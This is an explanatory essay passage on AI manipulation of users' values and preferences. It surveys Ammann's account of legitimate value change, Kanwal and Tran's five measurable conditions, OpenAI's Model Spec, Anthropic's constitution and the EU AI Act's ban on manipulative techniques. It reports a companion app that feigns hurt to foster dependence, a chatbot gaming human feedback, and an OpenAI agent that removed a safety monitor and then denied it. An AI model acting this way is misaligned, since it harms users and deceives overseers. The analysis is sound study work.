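If the manipulation is clumsy, users' approval is evidence against it and their disapproval is strong evidence of it. If manipulated users approve as often as everyone else, their answers aren't evidence either way. If they approve more often, approval is slight evidence of manipulation. An investigator who doesn't know how skilful the system is can't tell which case applies.

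The man's approval would mean more if he still gave it after a month away from the app, and after researchers explained that it learned to sound hurt because this kept people talking. But a year with the companion may also have changed what he thinks of such tactics, so investigators still need evidence about how the change came about.

### Ammann on legitimate value change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that they can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems increasingly affect these changes. She focuses on the process of change, taking the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures. A value change can be legitimate in this sense whether or not the new values are good.

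Her three main examples all end with someone who loves jazz, so the result can't distinguish them. Daniel finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks.

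Ammann proposes judging such cases by how far the person directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to choose. Finley is a mixed case. Finley wasn't coerced but hadn't gone looking for jazz, and the platform was pursuing revenue with a feed that can encourage compulsive viewing.

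The companion does badly by this standard if the man finds it harder each month to leave. A company could measure that by checking what share of users who try to cut down succeed. The tutor is a hard case because the girl didn't choose to start, and a ten-year-old may be a poor judge of when to stop. Ammann says her account still needs testing against parenting and education.

Some worthwhile changes can't be stopped halfway, such as those that come with having a child. Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes block a good change. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war unless everyone affected had a proper say. She thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

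Ammann also considers it wrong to prevent legitimate change, so by her reasoning a system could do harm even if it left everyone's values unchanged. An assistant that suggests hobbies by matching them to a fixed list of what its user already values might keep that person from discovering anything new. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people put a value into numbers and then stop noticing what the numbers leave out. For example, a school that tracks grade averages may pay less attention to curiosity.

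### Five conditions, and how to measure them

Kanwal and Tran turn similar concerns into limits on a system that is trying to improve a person's well-being. They propose five:

- *Inner coherence*: the system shouldn't cause too much conflict between the layers of someone's preferences. A person might work longer hours to support a family, for example, and end up neglecting it.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person shouldn't look back and wish that things had gone some other way that was readily available.
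- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences shouldn't move too far, or too fast, from where they would have gone under a comparison policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system shouldn't be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep that person's options open.

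Epistemic integrity is the easiest condition to measure, at least where the facts are known. Kanwal and Tran suggest tools such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between a person's stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose the man's friends do miss him. If he thought there was a 30 per cent chance that they didn't, his error was 0.3² = 0.09. If the companion's remarks raise this to 90 per cent, the error becomes 0.81 and the companion violates the condition, even if every remark was true, because the score measures what he ends up believing. The condition doesn't cover moral disagreement, so it doesn't apply if he has simply stopped valuing friendship.

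Researchers can estimate bounded influence by experiment, by assigning some people to the system and others to a comparison. Kanwal and Tran define the gap at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where θₜ is the person's preferences, π is the system's policy, π₀ is the comparison policy and d is a measure of distance. The gap must never exceed a fixed limit, and the gaps at all steps must not add up to more than a total budget B. The comparison can suit the setting. For an AI tutor it might be a human tutor, which avoids treating every lesson as interference.

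The formula has some odd consequences. Suppose the AI tutor leaves the girl's interest in music one point higher, on a ten-point scale, than a human tutor would have. If the gap lasts, it counts again every term, so a budget of 6 runs out after six terms. A manipulative push that soon wore off might never reach the limit. And because the formula compares averages, it could measure no influence from an app that was equally likely to drive someone to either of two opposite extremes.

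The other three conditions are harder to measure. To check inner coherence, a system has to infer which options each layer of preference favors, using only what people do and say. Kanwal and Tran would then compare the layers, for instance by counting how often two of them rank a pair of options in opposite orders.

A standard measure of empowerment is the amount of information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Someone who is equally likely to choose any of four plans, each reliably leading to a different evening, has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four plans end in the same conversation with an app, the person has 0 bits. The measure works in a simulation, but nobody can list all the futures open to a real person. Kanwal and Tran also want to count future beliefs and preferences among the options worth preserving.

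Reflective endorsement can be tested with just a survey, but it has the same weakness as the final-reward rule, because the system may have shaped the preferences the person ends up with. The companion would therefore pass this test. Applying the conditions together can detect more manipulation than checking approval alone, because a man who approves of the companion may still hold false beliefs about his friends.

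Kanwal and Tran call their mathematics a sketch and leave open how to represent preferences, where to set the limits and which comparison policy to use. They admit that limiting influence is a poor rule when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction, and may need intervention to recover their agency. They suggest stricter requirements for systems that persist, adapt to their users and influence them heavily, and simpler ones for the rest, such as a ticket-booking tool, which wouldn't need a model of its user's values.

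### Whose judgement is it?

Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a control problem, like keeping an aircraft level, in which a person's preferences are among the things being controlled. An obvious objection is that how a person's values develop is their own business. A system that checks whether someone's urges fit their deeper commitments has to decide what those commitments are and how much inner conflict is too much. Some people live with such conflict for years and may come to think it taught them something. A system that removed it would have decided for them that it was too much, even if the system was meant to help.

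No design is neutral, because every interface makes some actions easy and others hard, and over time this affects what people come to want. An AI companion with no policy on dependence still affects how dependent its users become, and so does one that ends each chat after an hour. Kanwal and Tran argue that if designers can't avoid influencing users, they should state openly which kinds of influence they allow, so that others can examine and dispute their choices.

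The reply is convincing about responsibility but doesn't establish that designers have the right to decide how people should develop. Some of the five conditions avoid the objection better than others. A rule against making someone's factual beliefs worse restrains the system without requiring a view about how that person should live, while a rule that keeps preferences coherent does require one. Letting users set the limits themselves would help, though their choice could also have been shaped by earlier conversations.

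### OpenAI's Model Spec

AI developers already face this choice when they write instructions for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganizes the document around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, cause as little harm as possible, be honest and transparent, support human agency and act with care. Supporting agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

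OpenAI's updated Model Spec addresses the objection about whose judgement counts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. OpenAI says that a model that optimizes for immediate approval fails people in the cases they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own.

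OpenAI therefore wants the model, which it now calls GPT, to consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI also requires GPT to support human oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down.

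This amounts to an endorsement test that GPT applies beforehand, while the actual person keeps the final say. At least in a first conversation, the advice has not yet changed the person who decides. The approach suits the angry email better than the companion, because the man chooses each evening to keep talking, and on any single evening he might make the same choice after reflection.

OpenAI also tells GPT to use past conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. If the man used GPT as his companion, a year of nightly chats would look like strong evidence of a preference that the chats had created.

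OpenAI has also used a test of intent. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, the company wanted its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". It applies a similar restraint to its own goal of benefiting humanity. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that models shouldn't pursue that goal on their own initiative. If they chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

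Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. This respects people's choices, but someone could switch off a safeguard because of a wish the system had encouraged. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

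OpenAI writes the Spec, trains its models to follow it, and provides much of what the public knows about how well they comply. It admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude on a document that relies more on character and judgement than on rules. The version published in January 2026 comes close to the looser test of reasoning. It allows Claude to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses.

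Anthropic also says Claude should treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person to be upset to discover. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that people would approve of on reflection, such as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

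These tests give sensible answers in both cases. The girl would hardly be upset to learn why the tutor chose a film score, and the music deserved her excitement. The companion's show of hurt was a poor reason to keep talking, and it never encouraged the man to see his friends. Their weakness is that Claude has to predict what people would mind or approve of. After a year of nightly conversations, the man might not mind at all, and Claude could predict that accurately and conclude that the companion had not manipulated him.

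Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour but that Claude may not always live up to it. The company promises to disclose such failures, for example in its models' system cards. The document covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations is an example of a check on actual use. But two of the study's researchers were employed by Anthropic, a Claude model did the grading, and outsiders can't easily repeat the study because it depends on private conversations.

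### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act has legal force, unlike the two companies' documents. Article 5(1)(a) bans placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
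3. This causes the person to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The ban therefore combines a test of reasoning with a test of harm, and compares what the person did with what they would have done without the technique. Regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to cause harm. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques in training, for instance by gaming human feedback. That could cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings. The guidelines allow lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and helps people weigh accurate information for themselves.

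These conditions allow the tutor, because it does no significant harm and leaves the girl able to decide. The companion would be difficult to prosecute. A regulator would need to identify a decision that the man wouldn't otherwise have made and connect it to significant harm, but he lost touch with his friends through hundreds of small choices. A neighbouring ban covers harm that builds up over time, but it applies to systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, and loneliness alone isn't on that list. The law also protects decisions more than values. A system could change what someone cares about by devious means and still comply with Article 5(1)(a), as long as no seriously harmful decision was likely to follow.

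The ban has applied since February 2025, and the provisions on fines since August 2025. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce it, but many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to these authorities, but Article 5 doesn't require a company to get their approval before releasing a companion app.

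In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million under data protection law. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no adequate way of checking their ages. Neither finding required the authority to show that the app had changed what anyone wanted.
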